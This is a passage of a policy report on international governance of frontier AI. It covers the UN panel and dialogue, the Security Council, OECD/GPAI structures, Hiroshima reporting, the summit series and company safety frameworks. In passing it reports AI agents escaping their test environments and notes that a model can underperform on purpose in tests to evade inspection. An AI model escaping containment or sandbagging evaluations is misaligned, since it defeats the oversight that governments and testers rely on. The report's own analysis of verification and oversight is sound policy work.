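The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary company commitments. It found them fragmented, concentrated at the corporate level and rarely shown to work. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. Governments also face what the members call an "evidence dilemma". Good evidence may arrive too late to act on, but if governments act before they have it, they may get the policy wrong.

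The members also looked at existing forums, including the AI summits, the OECD and the network of safety institutes, and judged each partial and ad hoc. They described a UN platform as "one promising option" for a permanent discussion between developers, governments and scientists. Because the panel is a non-prescriptive UN body, this is probably as close as it can come to recommending the UN.

At the launch, reporters mostly criticised what was missing. One from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before their release. Bengio and Ressa answered that making recommendations was not their job. A reporter from AFP objected that the IPCC had spent its early years explaining the science of climate change, and that this had not worked. Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the facts. He said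 that finding agreement on policy was the task of the Global Dialogue. This division of labour is sensible as long as the Dialogue carries out that task.

Fudan University's review was favorable overall but identified several weaknesses. The Panel had only a few months, and data on many subjects were thin. The reviewer wanted more on independent testing, incident reporting, and how to determine liability and verify the facts internationally after an AI agent causes damage. A central body would need this material. The reviewer also noted that rich countries and a foundation had paid for a project meant to serve the whole world, and argued that such support should bring shared capacity, transparent governance and joint ownership as well as the donors' ideas for the agenda.

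The report contains errors that suggest haste. According to the executive summary, over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the main text gives the year as 1940 and applies the figure only to the United States. The list of existing forums includes a "general purpose AI partnership", apparently meaning the Global Partnership on AI. These errors are small, but they matter because the Panel has little to offer governments besides its reliability.

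An annual report also goes out of date quickly. The Panel gave 45 per cent as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74 per cent for a new model, though the model used software tools. The Panel can publish briefs between reports, and it will have to do so often if governments are to rely on it for warnings.

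### From Geneva to New York

The Panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the meeting. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that world leaders, policymakers, academics and civil-society groups attended. Technology companies were also due to take part, according to Kawamori's earlier article, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. The four themes were safety, AI's opportunities, the divide between countries and human rights, so frontier AI was only part of the two-day agenda.

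Guterres made most of the announcements in Geneva. He set out four priorities, which the think tank IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He also announced a child safety pledge, a network for building AI skills, a Global Fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency. None of these would test or verify frontier models. The only document the resolution requires from each Dialogue is a summary drafted by the co-chairs, and it did not ask governments to negotiate a text in Geneva.

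The New York meeting in May 2027 could matter more. The Panel is due to deliver its first comprehensive report, and the co-chairs will consult governments to identify common understandings on priorities. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms. Supporters of a central body will have an opportunity to ask for a larger mandate, as will opponents who want a smaller one.

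### What a resolution could add, and what would need a treaty

Because the General Assembly created the Panel by resolution, it could change almost everything about the Panel with another one. It could let the members make recommendations or commission original research. It could set up the AI office that the advisers wanted in 2024, or a register where governments voluntarily report AI incidents. It could also create a committee of governments that meets whenever the Panel warns of a dangerous new capability. These changes would give the UN a role in assessment, incident reporting and emergency convening, which are three of a central body's tasks.

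The Assembly could also pay for the Panel from the UN's regular budget, to which all member states must contribute. This would be harder, because the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority of the states voting on budgetary questions. The appointment vote in February easily exceeded that threshold, but the committee vote on AI governance in November fell short, with 58 per cent of the votes cast in favour. States' support for the UN's work on AI evidently depends a great deal on what they are voting on. Even if the Assembly approved the funding, some of the money might arrive late or not at all. At the July briefing, Guterres complained that member states do not always pay in full or on time.

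Only a treaty could require states to admit inspectors, report accidents or make companies hand over models for testing. The General Assembly can help by adopting the text of such a treaty, which it can do without consensus. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test-ban treaty at a disarmament conference in Geneva, where every member had a veto. Supporters then took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority.

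Thirty years later that treaty is still not in force, because every state on a named list must ratify it and some, including the United States and China, have not. Its monitoring stations operate anyway under a provisional organisation, and an AI body might also be able to start its technical work early. However, a seismometer can detect a nuclear explosion from another country, while testing an unreleased model requires access to it. States could write an AI treaty that takes effect without the United States and China, but it would not give them access to unreleased models developed there.

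### The Security Council and the next Secretary-General

The Security Council can bind every member state without a new treaty. It is responsible for international peace and security, so the rule that bars the Panel from covering military AI does not apply to it. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. If an AI disaster persuaded its members to act, the Council could move faster than any other part of the UN.

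France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026, convened a high-level meeting on AI on the 23rd, where Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and secure channels for sharing information about threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed systems that would let states evaluate frontier AI and check whether others are keeping their commitments. He also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

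*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bengio also called for licensing of frontier AI. In July he had told reporters that the Panel must not make recommendations because they would politicise its work, and that many scientists, himself included, are active in policy debates. He is free to hold his own opinions, but the press introduced him in September as the Panel's co-chair, and a government that distrusts the Panel may not distinguish his views from the Panel's.

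The permanent members, each of which can veto a resolution, took different positions, which 尚 and 谭 (2026) describe in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua. The French foreign minister called for common rules and a global governance mechanism within the UN. China's ambassador urged solidarity and equal attention to development and security. Michael Kratsios, who spoke for the White House, said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and any dialogue to be between governments and to work by consensus. With the United States and Russia so opposed to common controls, the Security Council could not have passed a binding resolution on frontier AI.

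The same vetoes affect who runs the UN. Under the Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, so any permanent member can block a candidate. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. Seven candidates were running when the Council held its first informal poll in July (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Selection Process for Next UN Chief Begins*, 2026), but the Council had still not agreed on one by 4 December (Arab News, *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). The Charter has no provision for a failure to agree (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*, 2026).

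The choice of the next Secretary-General could matter a good deal for AI, because so much of the UN's work on it depends on whoever holds the office. Guterres appointed the advisers, recommended the Panel's members and proposed the fund. His successor will have to find support for the Panel without a dedicated budget, and would also draw up the next list of 40 members, since the first members' terms end in February 2029. Hickok and colleagues argue that building on the preliminary report and the Geneva initiatives will be a key task for the successor. The Charter also allows a Secretary-General to bring any threat to international peace before the Security Council, which is the closest thing the UN has to an emergency warning procedure for AI.

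One of the seven candidates, Rafael Grossi of Argentina, has led the IAEA and knows what inspections require. But any candidate who campaigned on international inspections of AI companies would risk an American veto, so the winner may well be someone who said little about such inspections.

### Norms or technical regulation

Even if states gave the UN more power over AI, it is not obvious that they should ask it to do technical work. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a working paper for the UN University, argued that a UN body should build norms and consensus instead of acting as a technical regulator. Safety expertise and computing power were concentrated in a few companies, mostly American, and the available tests could not prove a model safe, so a UN regulator would have had to rule on systems that it had little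 ability to examine.

Their alternative was more ambitious than the word "norms" suggests. They wanted the UN to consult countries on how much global risk from AI is acceptable, advocate a halt to dangerous research, and submit companies' safety plans to international scrutiny. The UN would also help poorer countries take part and arrange for developers to pass on skills to regulators. These steps would give technical capacity time to grow, so they were arguing about what the UN should do first and left room for a stronger regime later.

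The paper appeared in September 2023, shortly before governments opened the first AI safety institutes. One can now reply that the expertise exists and that the UN could borrow it. The Panel already does this on a small scale, with drafting staff from the UN University and rapporteurs from five other UN bodies. The IAEA is a better precedent. It has its own laboratory but also sends samples collected by its inspectors to laboratories in member states. A UN body could similarly ask institutes in several countries to test the same model separately and then compare their results. The Network's work on consistent methods would make that comparison more meaningful.

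But the IAEA has samples to send only because states have agreed to let its inspectors collect them. An institute can lend the UN a skilled tester, but not its access to companies' models. A company would be much less willing to share a model with an organisation that answers to 193 governments than with one government's testers, and its home government might not allow it.

Hausenloy and Dennis's advice therefore still looks right for the next few years, although lack of access is now a better reason for it than lack of experts. If states later want the UN to verify anything, they would probably do better to have it host a separate technical agency than to turn the Panel into one. The agency could have its own treaty, a smaller board and strict rules on secrecy, much as the IAEA does. The Panel could then keep publishing findings, including on the agency, without needing any government's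 approval.

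## The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), like the UN, could host a technical agency for AI. It is based in Paris, has 38 member countries, and has housed an energy agency and a nuclear agency for decades. Governments mostly use it to compare their policies, collect statistics and agree on standards. Since July 2024 the OECD has done its AI work jointly with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), whose members are 46 countries and the European Union.

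### Why GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work

GPAI began as a Canadian and French plan for an AI equivalent of the IPCC, to be called the International Panel on AI. Every G7 government except the United States supported the plan at a summit in Biarritz in 2019. The United States joined in 2020, partly to shape the project and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). The founders changed the name because the first Trump administration disliked its similarity to the IPCC's. The administration also wanted the OECD to host the secretariat. GPAI started in 2020 with 15 members.

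Andrew Wyckoff, the former OECD director who wrote the Brookings article, thinks GPAI's founders got the structure wrong. Two research centres, one in Montreal and one in Paris, organised the expert groups and so controlled most of the substantive work. Other members felt the partnership belonged to Canada and France. They also found it nearly impossible to pay for the work, because governments rarely have a legal way to give money to another government's research centre. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The uncertainty over funding made staff leave, and GPAI lost momentum.

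The members also disagreed about what GPAI was for. Many experts thought they would recommend policies, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere and that GPAI should supply practical tools. Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert network was producing definitions and classifications that governments could use, and it attracted experts who wanted results.

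The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023, which forced the members to decide what to do next. They failed to negotiate a new agreement, as GPAI (2024) recorded in a concept note, so they extended the existing one by six months. A working group then offered them a choice between moving the secretariat out of the OECD and merging with the OECD's AI programme, and they chose the merger. Ministers had two days in late June to comment on the final text, with silence counting as consent, and the partners announced the merger in New Delhi in early July.

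The merger was therefore partly a way to rescue the partnership. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That is a tenth or less of what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute, yet the partnership never secured a stable budget, even with the personal support of a French president and a Canadian prime minister. A central body founded from nothing could face the same problem.

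### How GPAI works now

Ministers meet in a Council, normally once a year, to set GPAI's general direction. The Plenary makes most decisions. All members meet there twice a year to approve reports, agree on a work programme and admit new members. A smaller Steering Group prepares these meetings but makes no decisions. Companies, trade unions, civil-society groups and technical experts can speak in the Plenary as observers. More than 500 experts contribute to GPAI's work. Centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo, funded by their own governments, run practical projects.

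The Plenary decides by consensus, and all members are formally equal, whether or not they belong to the OECD. But most of the secretariat's funding comes from the OECD's core AI budget, to which every OECD country contributes. The eight GPAI members outside the OECD each pay €20,000 a year, down from €54,000 before the merger, which comes to only €160,000 in total. Any member can also make voluntary contributions to particular projects. GPAI's members approve its budget together, but it then becomes part of the OECD's budget, which the OECD's own members adopt.

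The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists all 38 OECD members and eight other countries, which are Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. GPAI welcomed its newest members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, at a Council meeting in New Delhi in February (GPAI 2026). Its membership covers about a quarter of the UN's member states. It includes every member of the Network except Kenya, along with India and six Latin American countries that are outside the Network, but Senegal is its only African member.

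China is the most important country missing from both the partnership and the Network. To join the partnership, a country must commit to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, show that it promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights" at home and abroad, and be able to nominate qualified experts. All existing members must then agree.

The consensus rule is a firmer barrier to China's membership than the Recommendation or the human-rights condition. Any one of 46 countries could turn China down, and the United States joined partly to isolate it. The wording of the Recommendation is probably not an obstacle, since China accepted G20 principles that drew on it in 2019. The human-rights condition looks harder to meet, but the members admitted Saudi Arabia, so they evidently do not apply it very strictly. China would also have to want to join a partnership whose rules others wrote, and it has founded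 its own organisation in Shanghai. The Plenary can invite outside countries as observers, which would be an easier first step, but this too requires consensus.

### A definition that laws have copied

The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI in 2019 and updated it in 2024. It contains the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Five principles are for everyone who develops or uses AI, and cover shared benefits, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. Five more recommend policies to governments, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change. More than 50 countries have agreed to the principles, which are not legally binding.

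The definition of an AI system that comes with the Principles has probably had more influence than the Principles themselves. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases it as a machine that infers from its inputs what to produce. The output may be a forecast, text, advice or a decision, and it can affect the physical world or a digital one. The word "infers" matters because it excludes ordinary software that only follows rules written by a programmer. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use nearly the same wording.

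No government had to adopt this definition. Legislators copied it because it was ready when they needed one and because sharing wording with other countries makes work easier for companies and regulators. A central body could set standards in the same way. But the OECD's definition covers spam filters as well as the most capable models. To govern frontier AI, states would need to add a threshold, such as one based on computing power or dangerous capabilities. They will find that harder to agree on because it determines whose companies face inspection.

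### Counting incidents

The OECD also runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a public database of news reports about AI going wrong. Software finds the reports and groups those about the same event. The monitor distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system contributed to harm, from hazards, in which it could plausibly have done so. Hazards matter for frontier AI because governments would like to learn about near misses.

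However, the monitor depends on journalists, so it misses incidents they don't find out about. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* acknowledges that cases of AI agents escaping their test environments have intensified the debate about AI's risks. The British AI Security Institute disclosed its own July 2026 incident, but if a company kept a similar one quiet, it would not appear in the database.

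Researchers can use the monitor to study trends and to compare how countries describe the same kind of harm. It does not give governments early warning and, unlike the nuclear convention of 1986, imposes no duty to report. If states created such a duty, they would first have to define what counts as an incident, and the OECD's categories could help them do so.

### The Hiroshima reports

The OECD comes closest to monitoring AI companies through the Hiroshima reporting framework, which grew out of a G7 summit in that city in May 2023. By the end of that year, the G7 had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, including identifying risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who was applying the code, as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains.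 In response, the OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025, and it publishes the answers in full.

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. Companies explained how they look for and test for risks, protect their systems, document what their models can and cannot do, assign responsibility, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. They also described their spending on safety research and their efforts to make AI benefit society. Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI could take part if it was based in an OECD or GPAI country, or in another country that had committed to the Recommendation, so Chinese developers did not qualify.

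The OECD published 19 reports at first and had 25 by the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part, and so did Google, according to Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions. Nine reports came from Japan, whose government had started the Hiroshima process, and one came from a preparatory school in South Korea.

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports and surveyed 110 people who work on AI. They thought the framework was valuable, partly because filling in the questionnaire made companies clarify who was responsible for what. But the reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare, since some described a whole company and others combined company policies with details of particular models. Most answers were too general to check. Companies wrote that they tested their models for dangerous behaviour, but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and often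 didn't distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do.

Some of the vagueness came from the questions, many of which asked whether a company did something, not how. The developers of the largest models also gave little detail, linking instead to policies they had already published. Bogen and colleagues noted that the companies best able to give details, and under the most public scrutiny, may paradoxically give fewer.

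Version 2.0 addressed several of these complaints. The OECD (2026) launched it in Paris on 28 May, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It separates model developers from companies that build applications or just use AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. It also adds questions about AI agents. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) points out that this makes answers easier to count.

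More than 50 organisations promised to use the new version, and 31 reported between June and September 2026. The OECD published their reports on 2 October and had added four more by 19 November. Nine of the 31 reports came from France, up from none in 2025, and one of these was from the operator of the Paris metro. The OECD had launched the new version during France's G7 presidency. Companies seem more likely to take part when their own country has a leading role in the process, which is a bad sign for steady reporting over many years.

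At least 15 of the 25 organisations from the first round reported again, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI had promised to use version 2.0, but neither had been named in the 2026 list as of 19 November. Meta and xAI were not named in either year's list.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, contains the first detailed findings. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of these described specific ways of identifying the risks, and 16 explained how they manage agents over the life of a system. Only eight assessed the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. This last number is the most worrying, because an agent with access to a bank account or a power station can do much more damage than the same model answering questions. One of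 the eight was a tiny firm, so assessing the whole system does not require a large safety department.

The main limitation of these figures is that they are based on what organisations wrote about themselves. They also give a small consultancy the same weight as OpenAI, and all 31 organisations volunteered.

Nobody verifies whether the reports are true. The OECD's staff check that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They may ask for supporting information that is not public, and may remove an organisation from the list if it gave inaccurate information or acted against its own report. But the rules do not provide for an investigation, so a journalist, a whistleblower or a court would have to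 expose the problem. As a modest improvement, Bogen and colleagues suggested that companies state which parts of their reports an independent auditor has checked and what the auditor found.

Even unverified public reports give customers, journalists and courts something to hold a company to, and a central body could make answering the same questions mandatory. But the reports cannot reassure a rival government, which would have no reason to trust a company's description of its own safeguards.

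### Strong on policy, weak on models

The OECD's technical strength is its data on AI policy and the AI industry. It tracks national policies, publishes an index of countries' progress in applying the Recommendation, and keeps a catalogue of tools for making AI trustworthy. At the Council meeting in February 2026, ministers highlighted new live data on computing capacity and investment. Good figures on computing capacity would help a central body, because inspectors first need to know where the large data centres are and who owns them.

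That is very different from testing frontier AI. The ministers' list of key projects in February included analysing AI agents, helping governments write policies and studying AI in agriculture, but not testing models. The three expert centres test and pilot projects, mostly attempts to put responsible AI into practice. The OECD publishes advice on evaluation, such as *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, but it has no known laboratory for frontier models and no agreements giving its staff access to unreleased ones.

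GPAI could borrow testers from governments in the Network, since nearly all of them are also GPAI members. But like the UN, it could not use those testers' access to companies' models.

### What the OECD Council could set up

GPAI can approve reports and guidance, but it cannot bind anyone. Any serious expansion would go through the OECD Council, which consists of the OECD's 38 members and is separate from GPAI's Council. The OECD Council can adopt non-binding Recommendations, such as the one on AI. It can also adopt Decisions, which legally bind every member that does not abstain and can include monitoring, according to the OECD's overview of legal instruments.

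Under the OECD's founding convention, the Council normally acts by mutual agreement, with one vote per member. Any member can block a proposal by objecting. If a member abstains, the others can still adopt the proposal, which then applies only to them. The United States could therefore let its allies create binding rules on AI without accepting them itself. Each member must also complete the procedures its own constitution requires before a decision binds it.

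A decision on radioactive waste shows how far the Council can go. Some members were dumping the waste at sea, and others objected. The OECD's *Decision of the Council establishing a Multilateral Consultation and Surveillance Mechanism* (1977) required participating countries to give at least six months' notice of a dumping operation, or a year for a new site. They also had to describe the waste, the ship and the containers, and take account of expert advice.

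An international representative, normally from a country other than the one doing the dumping, then followed the operation from the dockside until the ship had its clearance certificate. The representative had "the duty and right to verify" by sight and with instruments. If the representative and the national supervisor disagreed about certain serious problems, such as faulty containers or a radiation hazard, the supervisor had to suspend the work. The national authorities could eventually resume it, but the agency's secretariat would then report the dispute to the other governments. The system lasted until 1996, by which time an international ban on dumping radioactive waste had made it pointless.

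In an AI version, a state would give notice before one of its companies released a model above a certain threshold, an international tester would examine the model, and a serious disagreement would pause the release while governments talked. The analogy has weak points. Inspectors could see the containers and measure their radiation, but an AI model can perform below its actual ability in tests. Countries joined the 1977 system voluntarily and could leave with six months' notice. Most governments also lack the legal power they would need to stop a private company's release.

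The Nuclear Energy Agency, which carried out these inspections, belongs to the OECD but has its own statute, director and steering committee. It can also admit countries from outside the OECD, as it did with Argentina in 2017. An AI agency within the OECD would need the same power to include India and Singapore, which belong to GPAI but not to the OECD.

The International Energy Agency is an even better model. It began within the OECD in November 1974, about a year after Arab oil producers imposed an embargo. A separate treaty requires its members to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports and to act together when supplies fail. The agency has its own governing board, which can make many decisions by weighted majority. It went ahead without France, an OECD member that did not join until 1992.

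States could combine these features in an AI agency. A decision of the OECD Council would give it premises, staff rules and legal immunities, and a separate treaty would set out its duties, voting rules and membership. This would avoid giving every GPAI member a veto over each inspection. However, the United States could block the agency by objecting in the Council. The eight GPAI members outside the OECD would have no vote on the Council's decision, despite GPAI's rules on equality.

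The energy agency's members also had a clear bargain, which GPAI's members lack. Each kept expensive oil stocks because the others did and would help in an emergency. Members of an AI agency might promise to warn each other when a model crosses a dangerous threshold and to share defences against it. A country with few testers of its own would have a good reason to join, but the United States, which already sees most frontier models first, would gain less.

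### A rich countries' club?

The practical case for making the OECD the hub is strong because it has permanent staff, regular member dues, established procedures and years of experience with AI policy. Wyckoff argues in the Brookings article that small groups of like-minded countries can move quickly and then bring in others. He points out that early G7 discussions led to the OECD's Principles, which became the basis for the G20's. He wants the UN to convene existing networks rather than build another organisation. As a former OECD director he is hardly neutral, but GPAI's troubles support his point about budgets and staff.

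Critics of the OECD answer that a rich countries' club has no right to write rules for the world. Most African and Asian countries are not members. A country that wants to join must accept principles that others drafted and then wait for every member to approve its entry. The fee is small, but a poor country may struggle to show that it has enough AI experts to nominate.

Wyckoff replies that inclusion can come later. He notes that GPAI nearly doubled its membership in four years and that the merged partnership covers six continents. The OECD is less uniformly rich than its reputation suggests, since its members include Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Türkiye. Governments also include outsiders through looser arrangements. By January 2026, 57 countries had joined a "friends" group supporting the Hiroshima process, according to Bogen and colleagues, and GPAI is developing its policy toolkit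 with non-member countries.

These replies are only partly convincing. Much of GPAI's growth came from the merger, which brought in all the OECD countries that had not yet joined. It admitted two more countries in the following year and a half. Supporting the code of conduct as a "friend" of the Hiroshima process does not give a country a vote in GPAI's Plenary. The existing members are also less like-minded than supporters suggest. The EU regulates AI by law while the Trump administration prefers self-regulation, and under the consensus rule each can block the other.

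How much the charge matters depends on the task. Countries outside the OECD can borrow a definition or a reporting form without caring much who wrote it. The charge matters more for verification, because an OECD inspectorate could examine American, European and Japanese companies but not their Chinese competitors, and the US government would be unlikely to accept that.

A body hosted by the OECD can still include China. The Financial Action Task Force has its secretariat at the OECD but chooses its own members, and China has been one since 2007. At the International Energy Agency, China has been an "association country" since 2015, which lets it take part in meetings and exchange data without a vote or a duty to hold oil stocks. China could more easily become an associate than a full member of an AI agency, but association would not give inspectors access to Chinese data centres.

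## The AI summit series

China is not a member of the Network or GPAI, but both China and the United States have sent delegations to every intergovernmental AI summit. That makes the summit series, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, unusually inclusive for a forum on frontier AI. The series is also loosely organised. Each host government chooses the guests and the subject, and over four summits the subject has shifted from the dangers of AI towards its uses.

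| Summit | Host's theme | Endorsers of the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' text) | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Action | 61 countries | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes |

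### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain wanted governments to acknowledge the risks of frontier AI and start studying them together. It invited 27 countries and the European Union, and all of them joined Britain in declaring that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether accidental or deliberate. China's signature was the main diplomatic success. However, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a smaller group of leaders met without China on the second day and agreed on a further statement about safety testing. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes around the same time.

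Six months later Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, where the leaders met by video. The hosts kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusivity. Officials from 27 countries and the EU reached agreement, according to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China declined to sign the Seoul Declaration but did not rule out taking part in later summits. The summit also led to the Network and to safety promises from AI companies, which have mattered more than the declaration.

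### Paris and the two refusals

France, with India as co-host, wanted a much bigger event. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* describes a plan to invite about 90 countries and nearly 1,000 leaders, executives, researchers and artists, and to hold two science days and a cultural weekend. Safety became part of a track on trust, alongside other tracks such as the future of work.

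RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes a draft of the final statement, leaked before the summit opened, as vague and without firm commitments. It also cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. According to The Wire, the version that 61 countries backed had "sustainable" in its title and called for coordination in global AI governance. The United States refused to sign it. An unnamed official told the *Financial Times* that the Americans disliked the language on multilateralism and international collaboration. Vice President J.D. Vance told the audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and attacked "excessive regulation".

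Britain, which had started the series, also refused to sign. The prime minister's office said it could not agree to every part of the text and would sign only what was in the national interest. It complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and neglected national security. The Americans, by contrast, apparently thought the text went too far towards global governance.

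### New Delhi and the return of the Americans

India was the first host from the Global South. It wanted to spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries and to attract investment. It opened the summit to the public, and 300,000 people came. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

The New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) covers seven subjects, including skills, energy efficiency and access to computing. Its signatories took note of several new voluntary schemes, such as a charter on spreading AI resources and a network of scientific institutions. The scheme closest to a central body's work is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of benchmarks, tools and good practice. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". On security, the signatories recognised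 the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

AI companies separately promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to test them in more languages. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, who complained that participants had urgently discussed loss of control and other risks in the corridors, but none of this reached the official outcome. The commercial results were easier to see, with India's technology minister expecting more than $200 billion of investment within two years.

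The United States endorsed this declaration, probably because it required so little. MeriTalk notes that the passage on voluntary measures matched the Trump administration's position. Brookings sees the endorsement as a possible sign that Washington will accept non-binding cooperation, even though the head of the US delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. China had already signed the Paris text, so endorsing this one was hardly a concession. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. Of the governments that signed at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list of endorsers.

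The foreign ministry's final list has 92 endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration, made up of 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Reports give different totals because governments kept joining after the summit. On 21 February the Indian government announced 88 endorsers, of which 86 were countries and two were organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 three days later (IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026)). The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89, including Bangladesh but not the other two, so it presumably dates from the days between. The foreign ministry's list also includes Colombia, which brings the total to 92.

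### The International AI Safety Report

Participants at Bletchley commissioned a report on what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Britain's new institute would host the writing group and Yoshua Bengio would chair it, as Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024) reported. The group presented an interim version in Seoul, then published the first full edition shortly before the Paris summit and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

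About 100 independent experts contribute to the report. Around 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The writers decide what goes in, and no government has to approve the text. The process resembles that of the UN Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, but the report covers only general-purpose AI and focuses on its risks, so it can go into more technical detail.

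The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers agents as well as models, and practical measures such as testing for dangerous capabilities. It also discusses "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to add specified safeguards or stop if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Brookings found the report concrete about testing methods and clear about how immature the benchmarks are.

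The report has kept the same subject even as the summits' focus has changed, probably because it is permanently based at the British institute. A summit host that cares little about safety therefore cannot simply drop it. But this also makes the report dependent on one government's money, and that government could now use the UN Panel as an excuse to stop paying.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

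The companies' promises had no host institution. Sixteen companies, including American, Chinese and Emirati ones, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*). Four more had joined by the Paris summit. Velasco and colleagues call the commitments the first agreement to cover advanced AI companies from so many parts of the world, though DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, were not among the 20.

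Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not bring the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. It also promised to assign staff and resources to this work, and to be open with outsiders, including governments. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the companies were to release details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France.

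The deadline had some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the last days before the Paris summit. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted only twelve companies with published policies. The other eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI), still had none in November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

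*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and who is responsible for doing so. The median score was about 18 per cent. A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall came from companies not using methods that others already used. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

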